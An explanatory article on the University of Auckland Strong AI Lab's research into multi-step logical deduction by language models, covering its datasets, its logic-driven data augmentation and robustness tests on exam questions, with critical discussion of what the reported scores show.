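# Multi-step logical reasoning in language models: the work of Michael Witbrock's Strong AI Lab

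## The Strong AI Lab and the task of multi-step deduction

The Strong AI Lab is a research group at the University of Auckland in New Zealand. Michael Witbrock, a professor of computer science, founded and directs it. Since 2020, part of the lab has worked on multi-step deduction in language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict words. The researchers want to know whether such a program can take facts and rules stated in ordinary English and apply several of the rules in turn to reach the conclusion that follows. Qiming Bao, a doctoral student in the lab until 2025, led much of this work.

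### From hand-written rules to natural language

Witbrock's background is in the older, symbolic branch of artificial intelligence. He earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2001 joined Cycorp, where he became vice president of research, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Michael Witbrock*. Cycorp builds Cyc, a store of common-sense knowledge written in a formal language so that a program can derive conclusions from it. *Knowledge Begets Knowledge*, by Witbrock, Matuszek and colleagues, reports that by mid-2004 Cyc held more than 2.2 million facts and rules about more than 250,000 terms, and that its inference engine combined over 700 specialised reasoners.

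The difficulty was entering rules. Lightly trained people could enter facts about terrorist attacks at 96 an hour, while human experts wrote about three rules an hour. Volunteers struggled even with a rule as simple as "cafés sell coffee", because they confused cafés in general with a particular café. Witbrock and colleagues attributed this to a mismatch between what formal reasoning requires and how people picture their own reasoning. A program that could reason over rules as people already write them would avoid the problem.

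After working at IBM Research, Witbrock returned to New Zealand in 2019 to run a new "Broad AI lab", according to University of Auckland's *ai for good* (2019). By 2022 the lab's papers carried the name Strong AI Lab. The government then put its investment at approximately $4 million. Bao's CV gives a larger figure, a grant totalling NZD 9.6 million from the Tertiary Education Commission, a government funding agency. Witbrock has since become chair of a panel that advises public agencies on their use of AI, according to University of Auckland's *University AI expert Witbrock tapped by government for advice* (2025).

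The University of Auckland staff profile *Professor Michael Witbrock* lists "Natural Language as a knowledge representation" first among his research interests. A knowledge representation is the form in which a machine stores knowledge; in Cyc, that form was a formal language. The profile's notice to prospective students gives the programme's rationale, that most existing knowledge is already stored in natural language, and its plan, to combine deep learning with techniques from symbolic AI. Witbrock is less specific about reasoning in the university's more recent *The architects of AI* (2024), where he speaks of "more reliable kinds of thinking" and gives causal inference as an example but does not discuss deduction by language models.

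Witbrock and Jiamou Liu supervised Bao's doctorate, which ran from February 2020 to September 2025. Alex Yuxuan Peng, Neşet Tan, Gaël Gendron, Zhenyun Deng and Tim Hartill appear repeatedly as co-authors, and Zhongsheng Wang led the paper on ChatLogic, a system that joins a language model to a program for formal logic. Bao's thesis, *Developing And Assessing Language Models For Logical Reasoning Over Natural Language*, sets out three objectives:

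- To improve performance on out-of-distribution tests of multi-step reasoning, meaning tests on problems that differ systematically from the training problems, for example in depth or rule order. The means is data augmentation: making new text by transforming existing text.
- To raise scores on real exam questions, with an augmentation method built on Abstract Meaning Representation, a graph of who does what to whom in a sentence.
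- To find out whether large language models that do well on logical reasoning leaderboards really have strong reasoning abilities. Bao words this one as an open question.

The last objective matters for the other two because, if a model can score well without reasoning, a higher score after augmentation may not mean better reasoning.

### Facts, rules and a question

*Multi-Step Deductive Reasoning Over Natural Language* (Bao, Peng and colleagues, 2022) defines each problem as a context, a question and an answer. The context holds facts ("Anne is rough") and rules ("Rough people are young"). The question is a statement, and the answer is true or false. In logical notation, a simple rule has the form A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ → B, which means that if all the conditions A₁ to Aₙ are true, the conclusion B is also true.

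One of their examples describes Anne, who is rough and blue, and gives six rules. Cold people are rough, rough people are young, and young people are cold. People who are rough and nice are green, and people who are rough and furry are blue. If Anne is green, she is blue. The question is whether Anne is cold.

The standard way to find out is forward chaining, which applies every rule whose conditions hold, adds the conclusions to the known facts, and repeats until nothing new follows.

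| Round | Known about Anne | Rule applied for the first time | New conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rough, blue | rough → young | young |
| 2 | rough, blue, young | young → cold | cold |
| 3 | rough, blue, young, cold | cold → rough | none |

So "Anne is cold" is true. Deriving this takes two rules, which makes the question's reasoning depth 2. "Anne is blue" has depth 0, since a reader can look it up. The remaining three rules are distractors that never apply, because nothing makes Anne green, nice or furry.

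Bao and colleagues define depth as the number of rules a question requires. The depth labels in the data they started from instead give the number of levels in the shallowest proof. The two numbers are the same for a straight chain like Anne's. They differ when a rule has two conditions and each needs a rule of its own, because that proof uses three rules but has only two levels.

Nothing in the context settles whether Anne is furry. Under the closed-world assumption, whatever cannot be derived from the given facts and rules counts as false, so the answer to "Anne is furry" is "false", and a rule with the condition "if Anne is not furry" would apply. Logicians call this treatment of "not" negation as failure. It can conflict sharply with ordinary usage. Given only the rule that a car without gas does not work, a closed-world reasoner concludes that the car does not work, since it cannot prove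 that the car has gas. *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (2021) describes a later, open-world version of the same data with a third answer, "Unknown".

The lab's work also relies on logical equivalence. Two statements are equivalent if they are true in exactly the same circumstances. "If someone is rough, they are young" rules out one kind of person, somebody rough and not young. "If someone is not young, they are not rough" rules out the same kind and no other. This second form is the contrapositive:

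A → B is equivalent to ¬B → ¬A, but not to ¬A → ¬B.

The false version is a common mistake, and exam writers test for it. *ReClor* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reproduces a question about an argument that starts from the premise that if laws aim at people's happiness, there is a basis for criticising them. The next step is that if laws do not have that aim, there is no such basis. The correct answer describes this error.

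Replacing a rule with an equivalent statement is safe in classical logic, but it can change what follows in a closed-world problem that uses negation as failure. Suppose we replace "rough people are young" in Anne's problem with its contrapositive, "people who are not young are not rough". Nothing now shows that Anne is young, so she counts as not young. The new rule then makes her not rough, which contradicts a stated fact.

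### RuleTaker, the starting point

The lab has worked with two kinds of language model. An encoder model, such as BERT, RoBERTa or DeBERTa, turns a text into numbers. Researchers then fine-tune it (train it further on examples of one task) to predict the right answer from those numbers. For a true/false question, the model produces a single score, and a score above zero means "true". For an exam question with four options, it scores each option together with the passage and question, and chooses the option with the highest score. A generative model, such as GPT-4, writes its answer as text and can also write out its steps if a user asks, while an encoder model fine-tuned in this way gives only scores.

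In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) tested whether an encoder model could learn the task. They called their models RuleTakers. To make the data, they generated small random sets of logical facts and rules, used forward chaining to derive everything that followed, chose true and false statements as questions, and translated the facts, rules and questions into English with simple templates. Each dataset had 100,000 examples, half with the answer "true" and half "false", so guessing would score 50%.

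RoBERTa reached 99% accuracy on new problems of the same kind. After training on questions up to depth 3, it still answered 97.6% of depth-5 questions correctly. When it was trained only up to depth 2, its accuracy at depth 5 was 37.2%, which is worse than guessing. A model trained only on depth-0 questions also scored below chance on deep questions. Clark and colleagues explain that this model had learned to call every statement false unless the context contained it, while the correct answer to most deep questions was "true".

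They also tested how deleting sentences affected RoBERTa's answers. If a conclusion depends on a particular fact or rule, removing that sentence should change the answer from true to false. RoBERTa's answer changed only 81% of the time, whereas a formal theorem prover's would change every time. Deleting an irrelevant sentence left the answer unchanged in more than 99% of cases. These results are better evidence than the headline accuracy because they show how often the answer depends on the right sentences.

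Wording also had a large effect on accuracy. Crowdworkers rephrased some of the problems, for example by changing "Alan is blue" to a remark that Alan often feels rather blue. The best model not trained on rephrased problems scored 66.6% on them overall and about 25% at depth 4. Adding rephrased examples to the training data raised the overall score to 98.8%. Clark and colleagues concluded that a model can imitate the input-output behavior of a formal reasoner in this limited setting, but left open whether it is actually reasoning.

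The name ParaRules originally referred only to the rephrased problems, but the Auckland papers use PARARULES for the whole collection, most of which is template English. Bao and colleagues count roughly 588,000 training examples in the collection, of which nearly half have depth 0 and only 7,325, about 1%, have depth 5. An average score over such a set is a poor measure of performance on long chains. The lab later built PARARULE-Plus, a dataset of deeper problems, to correct the imbalance.

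### What a high score can hide

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* that a model could score close to 99% without applying the rules. They used an even simpler class of problems, with no negation and no variation in wording. They first proved that BERT was big enough to solve these problems by setting its parameters by hand so that each layer after the first carried out one round of forward chaining. This hand-set model solved every problem up to depth 10.

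Zhang and colleagues then trained an ordinary BERT on examples generated either by choosing facts and rules at random and working out the answers, or by choosing the answers at random and finding facts and rules to fit. Both methods can produce any problem in the class, and forward chaining solves all of them the same way. BERT trained on examples from the first method scored 95.5% on depth-6 problems from that method but 57.3% on depth-6 problems from the second. When it was trained on the second and tested on the first, accuracy was already down to 53.0% at depth 2. Training on both mixed together brought near-perfect scores again, but accuracy at depth 6 fell to 55.2% when they changed the second method slightly.

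BERT had learned statistical regularities instead. One is that problems with more rules are more likely to have the answer "true", because more rules give more ways to prove a statement. In the first dataset, the answer was "true" well over half the time for problems with over 40 rules. This regularity is hard to remove because it follows from logic itself, as adding a rule can never undo a proof in problems without negation. Zhang and colleagues could balance the data for one such regularity, but they argue that there are too many to remove all at once.

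The order of the rules can also serve as a cue if the generating program always lists them in the order a proof uses them. So can the wording of an answer or its position among the options. A high score alone therefore does not show whether a model relies on cues. To find out, a test has to change the cues while keeping the logic the same, as the lab's later tests with altered problems do.

### CONCEPTRULES and the exam questions

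CONCEPTRULES, which Tim Hartill made in 2020, is a second collection of generated rule problems, with depths up to 3. Its simplified version has 385 entities, 7 relations and rules in a fixed order. The full version has 4,048 entities, 24 relations and shuffled rules. A researcher can train a model on one version and test it on the other, but a drop in accuracy could then come from the new vocabulary, the change in rule order or both.

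ReClor and LogiQA come from exams written for people. ReClor has 6,138 four-option questions, mostly from the GMAT and LSAT, the American admission tests for business and law schools. Yu and colleagues checked whether the wording of the options gave away the answers. Right answers were slightly longer than wrong ones, about 23 word pieces against 22, and 65% of the options containing the word "motive" were right, compared with 25% expected by chance. They then trained models on the options alone and put the test questions that these models could answer into an EASY set. Leading models of the time did well on that set but scored near chance on the remaining questions, the HARD set. Graduate students did about equally well on both.

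ReClor is also an indirect test of deduction. Only 4.6% of its test questions ask what follows logically from the premises. Far more ask for a flaw in an argument, an unstated assumption, or a fact that would weaken it.

*LogiQA* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) is closer to the task of multi-step deduction. Its 8,678 questions come from China's civil service exam and were translated into English, and its test questions are sorted by type of deductive reasoning. The best model in 2020 scored 35%, compared with 86% for postgraduate students. A later release has 15,937 entries in Chinese and English, according to *Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025).

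Some LogiQA questions need barely one step, but others need a chain of deductions. In one, a football coach picks from six players, U to Z. Exactly one of V and X must be on the field. V is off only if U is off. If W is on, so is X, and if Y and Z are both on, so is W. Suppose U and Z are on. Then V must be on, so X is off, so W is off, and so Y is off. Three of those four steps use a contrapositive. Forward chaining over the "if" rules as stated could not start, because having U and Z on does not satisfy the full condition of any rule.

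## Training on deeper rule chains and on logically rewritten sentences

The lab has tried two main ways of improving multi-step deduction. In 2022 its researchers built a network that goes over the rules repeatedly, and a dataset with many more long rule chains. From 2023 they trained models on sentences rewritten according to laws of logic. Both efforts raised some scores substantially, but several of the gains have explanations other than better deduction.

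### A network that goes over the rules repeatedly

In their 2022 study, Bao and colleagues asked whether a network designed for repeated inference would do better than a general pretrained model such as RoBERTa. They started from DeepLogic, a network for symbolic logic programs that takes in text one character at a time, and adapted it to English words. They called the result IMA-GloVe-GA, after iterative memory attention, the GloVe word vectors and gated attention. It works as follows:

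1. GloVe supplies a vector of 100 numbers for each word. Words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors.
2. A gated recurrent unit, a small network that processes a sentence word by word and keeps a running summary, turns the question into a vector q and each rule into a vector rᵢ.
3. The network's working state s starts as the question, so s = q.
4. The network compares the state with every rule. It joins the vectors [s; q; rᵢ; (s − rᵢ)²; s ⊙ rᵢ], where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and computes a score eᵢ from them. The rule's attention weight is gᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σₖ exp(eₖ), so the weights of all the rules add up to 1.
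5. The network goes through the rules and updates its state with hᵢ = gᵢh̃ᵢ + (1 − gᵢ)hᵢ₋₁. Here hᵢ₋₁ is the state before rule i, and h̃ᵢ is the state that the rule proposes. A weight near 0 leaves the state as it was, and a weight near 1 replaces it.
6. The network repeats steps 4 and 5, for at most four passes, and then outputs a score for "true".

In the problem about Anne, an ideal run would start from "Anne is cold", give most weight to "young people are cold", and move the state towards "Anne is young". The next pass would pick out "rough people are young", because "Anne is rough" is a stated fact. Training corrects only the final answer, so the network need not work this way. If each pass applies one rule, four passes are one too few for a depth-5 question.

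Gated attention raised accuracy on PARARULES by an average of 7.8 percentage points over the same network with DeepLogic's simpler attention. RoBERTa-Large still scored higher, with 96.7% against the gated network's 87.9% on questions up to depth 5. The gap was wider, at 94.9% against 74.1%, when the test included problems that crowdworkers had rephrased. Bao and colleagues suggest that pretraining explains RoBERTa's lead, since their network learned everything except its word vectors from the rule problems.

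The order changed in one test on CONCEPTRULES V1, where they trained on one version of the data and tested on the other.

| Trained on | Tested on | IMA-GloVe-GA | RoBERTa-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified | Simplified | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Simplified | Full | 74.7% | 50.3% |
| Full | Full | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Full | Simplified | 85.1% | 92.7% |

Bao and colleagues concluded that RoBERTa had learned to depend on the fixed rule order of the simplified version and failed on the full version because its rules are shuffled. That is plausible, but the full version also has a much larger vocabulary and leaves out negation as failure. RoBERTa also does better when trained on the full version and tested on the simplified one. A cleaner test of the rule-order explanation would shuffle the rules in the simplified test set and change nothing else. It is also unclear whether their own network's architecture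 explains its advantage over RoBERTa. In the PARARULES runs, the researchers reshuffled the rules for every small batch of training examples. If they did the same for their own network on CONCEPTRULES but not for RoBERTa, the shuffling could account for some of that advantage.

The results by depth on CONCEPTRULES V2 are also hard to interpret. When trained only on depth-3 questions, RoBERTa scored 83.1% at depth 1, while IMA-GloVe-GA scored 98.7%. But when trained only on depth-1 questions, both models scored almost 99% at depth 3. RuleTaker models trained only on shallow questions had failed badly on deep ones, so these high depth-3 scores may mean that the deeper CONCEPTRULES questions do not require a full chain.

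### PARARULE-Plus

Bao and colleagues built PARARULE-Plus, a dataset of about 400,000 problems spread evenly over depths 2 to 5. A program generates the problems by filling templates with people or animals and their attributes, and some of the rules contain negation. In a typical depth-2 problem, Erin is strong, strong people are kind, and kind people are wealthy, so Erin is wealthy.

They fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large on part or all of PARARULES, with and without the new data, and tested it on PARARULES questions of each depth.

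| Depth of test questions | PARARULES to depth 2 | Same, with PARARULE-Plus | PARARULES to depth 5 | Same, with PARARULE-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.1% | 94.6% | 95.3% | 96.3% |
| 1 | 94.3% | 87.7% | 90.9% | 88.1% |
| 2 | 93.3% | 86.8% | 90.2% | 83.9% |
| 3 | 56.2% | 77.1% | 90.7% | 82.6% |
| 4 | 48.1% | 67.5% | 88.8% | 83.2% |
| 5 | 45.2% | 66.1% | 93.3% | 93.4% |

When the PARARULES training questions went only to depth 2, adding PARARULE-Plus raised RoBERTa's accuracy at depth 5 by 20.9 points but lowered it at depth 1 by 6.6 points. The gain shows that training on deep problems from one set of templates partly carries over to another. It does not show that RoBERTa learned to extrapolate to unseen depths, because PARARULE-Plus contains tens of thousands of depth-5 problems.

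The last two columns show less benefit from PARARULE-Plus. When RoBERTa was trained on PARARULES questions of every depth, adding PARARULE-Plus raised its score by only 0.1 points at depth 5 and lowered it by 2.8 to 8.1 points at depths 1 to 4. PARARULES was short of deep questions, but 7,325 of them seem to have been enough for RoBERTa.

In one comparison, more varied wording helped more than extra depth. When Bao and colleagues trained RoBERTa on PARARULES up to depth 3, it scored 85.6% at depth 5. Adding PARARULE-Plus raised the score to 88.8%, whereas adding the rephrased problems, of which there were only about 2,000, raised it to 91.6%. Some of the rephrased problems may also be deep, so the wording may not explain the whole gain.

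### From a sentence to a graph and back

Templates can supply any number of rule chains, but the resulting text does not look much like exam questions. *Abstract Meaning Representation-Based Logic-Driven Data Augmentation for Logical Reasoning* (Bao, Peng and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduces AMR-LDA, a method that can rewrite ordinary sentences. It works on a sentence's Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a graph of who does what to whom.

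A language model trained to convert sentences into graphs turns "If Alan is kind, then Bob is clever" into a graph with one part for Alan being kind and another for Bob being clever. A link labelled "condition" marks the first part as the condition for the second. A program applies the contraposition law by swapping the two parts and adding a negation mark to each. It applies the implication law by replacing the condition link with "or" and negating the first part. A second language model then turns the changed graph back into English.

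| Law | Original sentence | Rewritten sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Contraposition: A → B ≡ ¬B → ¬A | If Alan is kind, Bob is clever. | If Bob is not clever, Alan is not kind. |
| Implication: A → B ≡ ¬A ∨ B | If Alan is kind, Bob is clever. | Alan is not kind or Bob is clever. |
| Commutative: A ∧ B ≡ B ∧ A | Eagles are clever and wolves are fierce. | Wolves are fierce and eagles are clever. |
| Double negation: A ≡ ¬¬A | The bald eagle is strong. | The bald eagle is not weak. |

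In the double-negation example, "strong" and "not weak" are not truly equivalent. To avoid awkward sentences with two "nots", the program adds one negation and replaces the adjective with its opposite from WordNet, a dictionary database. But an eagle of middling strength is neither strong nor weak, so "not weak" can be true when "strong" is false. The same problem affects "beautiful" and "not ugly", another of the paper's examples.

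Turning graphs back into text causes other errors. In one exam question, a premise says that people with no keyboarding skills cannot use a computer. The implication law should give "you have keyboarding skills or you cannot use a computer", but the generated sentence begins with "Whether" and is not a complete statement. In another example, Sarah wakes up early and then has coffee, but the rewritten sentence puts the coffee first. The two sentences are equivalent in propositional logic, but many readers would think the events happened in a different order.

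For encoder models, Bao and colleagues used the rewritten sentences in an extra round of training before fine-tuning on the exam questions. Each original sentence s came with an equivalent sentence s⁺ and a non-equivalent one s⁻, which they made by adding or removing a negation or by picking another sentence at random. The model learned to minimise a contrastive loss:

L = −Σ log [exp(h(s, s⁺)) / (exp(h(s, s⁺)) + exp(h(s, s⁻)))]

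The function h scores how closely the model's internal representations of two sentences match. If both pairs get the same score, the loss for that example is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls towards zero as the equivalent pair's score rises above the other pair's. Training therefore moves the representations of equivalent sentences closer together and pushes those of non-equivalent sentences apart, even when the sentences share nearly all their words.

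GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received no extra training. Instead, the program added rewritten sentences to the passage and the answer options in their prompts. For example, if the passage supports only the contrapositive of the correct option, the prompt includes that contrapositive, so the model has one less step to work out.

### The exam scores

Bao and colleagues compared AMR-LDA with AMR-DA, an earlier method that makes random changes to the graph, such as removing or swapping parts, without following laws of logic. The table shows test accuracy for DeBERTaV2, a large encoder model, and for GPT-4.

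| Method | DeBERTaV2, ReClor | DeBERTaV2, LogiQA | GPT-4, ReClor | GPT-4, LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 70.46% | 39.62% | 89.60% | 53.88% |
| AMR-DA | 75.90% | 30.10% | 85.60% | 56.06% |
| AMR-LDA | 77.63% | 39.88% | 90.20% | 58.06% |

DeBERTaV2 gained 7.2 points on ReClor, and almost 9 on its HARD set, where the wording of the options offers fewer clues to the answer. Random graph changes produced 5.4 of the 7.2 points, so at most 1.8 points can come from the laws of logic. On LogiQA, which is closer to multi-step deduction, DeBERTaV2 gained only 0.3 points. RoBERTa-Large gained 3.7 points on ReClor and 3.6 on LogiQA.

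The GPT-4 result put the lab at the top of the public ReClor leaderboard. Bao's thesis, *Developing And Assessing Language Models For Logical Reasoning Over Natural Language*, describes the lab as the first group to score above 90% on the hidden test set. But GPT-4 alone scored 89.60%. AMR-LDA added 0.6 points, or six more correct answers out of 1,000, and the standard error of a score near 90% on that many questions is about 0.9 points. The record therefore mainly reflects GPT-4's own ability. AMR-LDA's gain of 4.2 points on LogiQA is better evidence for the method, although random graph changes gave about half as much.

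If the laws of logic were responsible for the gains, adding more of them might be expected to help steadily. Bao and colleagues tested this with small training sets of equal size and measured accuracy on the validation questions, the ones set aside for development. For DeBERTaV2 the results went in opposite directions on the two exams:

| Laws in the training data | ReClor | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|
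| Contraposition | 81.80% | 32.25% |
| Contraposition, double negation | 72.20% | 45.46% |
| Contraposition, double negation, implication | 79.40% | 38.24% |
| All four | 78.80% | 40.55% |

Adding double negation, which replaces a word like "strong" with "not weak", lowered scores by 9.6 points on ReClor but raised them by 13.2 points on LogiQA. Swings this large in both directions look more like instability in training than the effect of any particular logical law.

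### Rewritten rules and chain-of-thought prompting

Bao and colleagues tested the method more directly on PARARULE-Plus by replacing some rules with equivalent ones and keeping the original answers. For example, "Strong people are kind" became "If someone is not kind then they are not strong". The team compared RoBERTa after AMR-LDA training with RoBERTa trained on sentences from LReasoner, a template-based system from *Logic-Driven Context Extension and Data Augmentation for Logical Reasoning of Text* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2022). Both models scored 100% on the original depth-2 problems. On the altered problems, the AMR-LDA model scored 99.73% and the LReasoner model 74.00%.

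This is the clearest sign that training on equivalent sentences can make a model less sensitive to the form of a rule. However, the comparison favours AMR-LDA, because its training sentences used the same kinds of names and adjectives as the test, and LReasoner's templates often failed on such sentences. For example, from a sentence about a small bald eagle and a mouse, LReasoner produced "If it is not small, then it will be not the bald eagle". Bao and colleagues give no score for RoBERTa without either kind of training, so the benefit of each over no such training is unknown.

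The answers in this test also depend on classical logic, although PARARULE-Plus follows the closed-world assumption. As in Anne's problem, a closed-world reasoner cannot use the contrapositive to derive a new fact, so it would no longer conclude that Erin is kind and therefore wealthy, but the answer key still counts "Erin is wealthy" as true.

The dataset may also allow a shortcut. In the paper's two example problems, which have 16 questions in total, the answer is "false" for every question containing "not" and "true" for all the others. If the whole dataset follows this pattern, a model could answer every question correctly without reading the rules. The LReasoner model cannot have relied on this cue alone, because rewriting the rules made it perform worse.

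Bao and colleagues also tried chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. GPT-4's score on ReClor fell from 89.60% to 24.80%, about what guessing among four options would give. With the same prompting, GPT-4 scored 27.03% on LogiQA, and GPT-3.5 scored about 25% on both exams. The paper cites an earlier study that found a drop on 100 questions, but does not explain why accuracy would fall to chance.

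A fault in the setup seems more likely than a complete loss of reasoning ability. For example, the scoring program might have picked up the wrong letter from a long answer, or the output might have stopped before GPT-4 reached its choice. Evidence from newer models also suggests that reasoning before answering helps. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested eight reasoning models on the law school exam, one of ReClor's two main sources. One model got every question right. Removing the reasoning phase lowered the leading models' accuracy by up to 8 points, mostly on logical reasoning questions.

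### Later work on graphs and equivalence

*LFC-DA* (Li, 2025) kept the contrastive loss but replaced the graphs with logical formulas. A program extracts a formula from a sentence and searches for others that follow from it, and a generative model then puts them into words. The program also applies invalid rules, such as inferring Y → X from X → Y, to produce wrong examples. With this method, RoBERTa-Large scored 59.7% on ReClor and 40.1% on LogiQA, compared with 56.7% and 37.8% with AMR-LDA. Li used only one random seed and did not match the rules or templates across methods, so the three-point lead on ReClor is weak evidence that formulas are better. In Li's runs, LReasoner also beat AMR-LDA on ReClor, the reverse of what Bao and colleagues found.

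Other researchers have tested whether newer models benefit from having AMR graphs in their input. In *On the (In)effectiveness of AMR Augmentation for Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Staiano and Sullivan (2026) fine-tuned two generative models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on 13 tasks with and without the graphs and found no consistent improvement. After training on LogiQA alone, Qwen scored 70.9% with plain text and 69.9% with graphs, while Llama scored 55.7% and 57.2%. The researchers attributed larger gains in earlier work to unusually weak text-only baselines.

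They then measured how well the models could predict a description of the relations in a sentence. Adding the graph helped, but adding a list of its nodes without the relations helped about as much, apparently because the models already get the relations from the text. Raut, Zhu and Pacheco (2025), in *Can LLMs Interpret and Leverage Structured Linguistic Representations?*, found one clear benefit, in dialogue summaries by Llama 3.1. The summaries' similarity to human ones rose from 66% to 76% when the prompt had no worked examples, but by only one point when it had three.

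These studies weaken the argument that AMR gives newer models information they lack. They do not test AMR-LDA directly, because it uses the AMR graph only to produce new sentences and does not give the graph to the model.

Later evidence better supports the idea of training on equivalence. In *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) rewrote the rules in reasoning problems while keeping the facts, question and correct answer the same. OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B changed their answers on 21% to 38% of the problems, about 20 percentage points more often than when they were given the same problem twice. Explaining the laws of equivalence in the prompt raised Gemini's accuracy on the rewritten problems from 67.7% to 70.4% and slightly lowered Qwen's.

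Liu and colleagues' own method, LoGIST, converts each problem into a decision diagram, a graph of true-or-false choices that is the same for all logically equivalent versions. A separate network, trained contrastively, turns these diagrams into vectors that feed into the language model. With Llama-3.1-8B trained by reinforcement learning, LoGIST cut the share of changed answers from 37.1% to 16.6% and raised accuracy on rewritten problems from 62.7% to 66.8%. The smaller gain in accuracy means that many of the newly consistent answers were wrong.

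## How models fare when a logic problem is altered

If a model follows the logic of a problem, its answer should stay the same when researchers shuffle the rules or restate one in an equivalent form, but change when they delete a rule that the proof needs. A good test includes both kinds of change, because a model that ignores the rules will also give the same answer when they are restated.

*RobustLR* (2022) applied this approach to rule problems like the one about Anne. Some of its changes involved logical operators, such as "not", and others restated rules in equivalent forms. Language models fine-tuned on deduction data handled neither kind of change reliably and were least consistent with negation. *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) added distracting text and counterfactual statements to LogicBench, an existing set of logic questions.

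### Exam questions without their right answer

Bao, Gendron and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of Large Language Models*, altered exam questions instead of rules. They worked with ReClor, LogiQA and LogiQAv2, the enlarged later release of LogiQA, and called the results ReClor-plus, LogiQA-plus and LogiQAv2-plus. Each has three altered sets:

- Shuffle-Order puts the four options in a new order, in case a model has memorised the position of the right one.
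- Replace-Answer changes the text of the right option to "none of the other options is correct". It also adds a sentence to the question telling the model that it can say there is no correct answer.
- Shuffle-RepAns makes both changes.

In the ReClor question about keyboarding skills, people without them cannot use a computer, and people who cannot use a computer cannot write their essays with a word processor. The right option, that anyone who can write essays this way has at least some keyboarding skills, follows by contraposition. The three wrong options all confuse a rule with its converse. One is that anyone who cannot write essays with a word processor has no keyboarding skills. In the Replace-Answer version, a model can no longer look for the one valid conclusion and has to reject all three invalid ones.

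The table gives accuracy for two generative models that were not trained on these exams and for the encoder model that the lab trained with AMR-LDA.

| Model and exam | Original | Shuffle-Order | Replace-Answer | Shuffle-RepAns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, ReClor | 57.02% | 57.34% | 19.19% | 18.47% |
| GPT-4, ReClor | 87.35% | 84.05% | 14.54% | 13.12% |
| GPT-4, LogiQA | 43.24% | 52.83% | 10.07% | 16.86% |
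| GPT-4, LogiQAv2 | 52.30% | 26.16% | 17.31% | 16.86% |
| AMR-LDA, ReClor | 81.20% | 81.20% | 33.60% | 33.60% |

Bao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had seen the public questions during training and had not learned to reason in general. The results with shuffled answers fit this explanation poorly. If GPT-4 had memorised the positions of the answers, shuffling should have hurt it most on ReClor and LogiQA, which were public before its training, and least on LogiQAv2, which came out later. Instead, GPT-4 lost 3.3 points on ReClor, gained 9.6 on LogiQA and lost half its score on LogiQAv2.

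Another possible explanation is a mistake in the shuffled LogiQAv2 prompts. Alpaca-7B, a small generative model that the team had fine-tuned on all three exams, dropped from 64.1% to 21.6% on that set but only from 71.0% to 65.6% on shuffled ReClor. The encoder models, which receive the questions in a different format, did not lose accuracy. GPT-4 has the same Shuffle-RepAns score on LogiQA and LogiQAv2, and GPT-3.5 scores 25.83% on both, so somebody may have copied one dataset's results in place of the other's.

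The fall on Replace-Answer is much larger and appears on every exam. GPT-4 chose wrong options so often that it scored well below the 25% expected from guessing. It may have been choosing whatever looked most like an answer, as the team suspected, but the test also has two weaknesses. First, the prompt asks for only a letter but also allows the model to say that no answer is correct. A model that said so would have judged the options correctly without giving a letter to score. Second, when a ReClor question asks which option would most weaken an argument and the best one has been removed, the second best may be a reasonable choice.

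Unfamiliarity with "none of the above" answers also seems to matter. *Evaluating the Rationale Understanding of Critical Reasoning in Logical Reading Comprehension* (2023) reports on new questions written about ReClor's options. When "None of the above choices" was right, accuracy was 32.0% overall. It was 13.7% when the worked examples in the prompt included no such case, and still only 40.9% when they did. The substitution also makes no sense for questions that already offer "all of the above", so *None of the Others* (2025), which applied it to MMLU, a large collection of exam questions on many subjects, first used a script to filter these out.

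The encoder models score each option separately, so the order of the options cannot affect them. They also cannot check the statement "none of the other options is correct", because their input does not include the other options when they score it. Their low scores on Replace-Answer are therefore weak evidence about their reasoning.

### Training on altered questions

More training on ordinary questions did not help with altered ones. When Bao and colleagues merged the training questions from all three exams, AMR-LDA's accuracy on the original ReClor questions rose from 81.2% to 97.0%, but on Replace-Answer it fell from 33.6% to 29.0%. Chain-of-thought prompting made little difference to most models. Only GPT-4 improved consistently, and it still had difficulty with the Shuffle-RepAns questions. Larger models were no more robust either, at least among LLaMA models of 7 billion to 65 billion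 parameters.

According to the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), the usual remedy is to add altered problems to the training data. The Auckland team tried this with different proportions of altered questions. In a talk at the University of Melbourne, *Assessing and Enhancing Language Models for Complex and Robust Logical Reasoning*, Bao (2023) reported that scores improved only when the training set had more than 10,000 examples and a relatively large share of them were altered. ReClor and LogiQA each have fewer than 10,000 questions, so the larger training sets probably came from LogiQAv2. The threshold may therefore reflect a difference between the exams as well as the amount of data.

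Even where training helped, the models may have learned a shortcut. In Replace-Answer, "none of the other options is correct" is the right choice every time it appears. A model trained on enough of these questions can learn to pick that option without reading the passage. To prevent this, the training and test sets would need questions in which that option is wrong.

The team's accounts also differ on whether logic-driven rewriting like AMR-LDA's helps generative models. According to the paper, it made both encoder and generative models more robust, but Bao told the Melbourne audience that it had not helped generative models on the altered questions.

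### Finding a rule from examples

In *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners*, Gendron, Witbrock and colleagues (2023) tested whether models can work out a rule for themselves, which deduction does not require. They gave models a few examples of an unstated rule and asked them to apply it to a new case. In one task, the model sees several lists before and after a change, such as swapping the first two items with the next two, and has to change another list in the same way.

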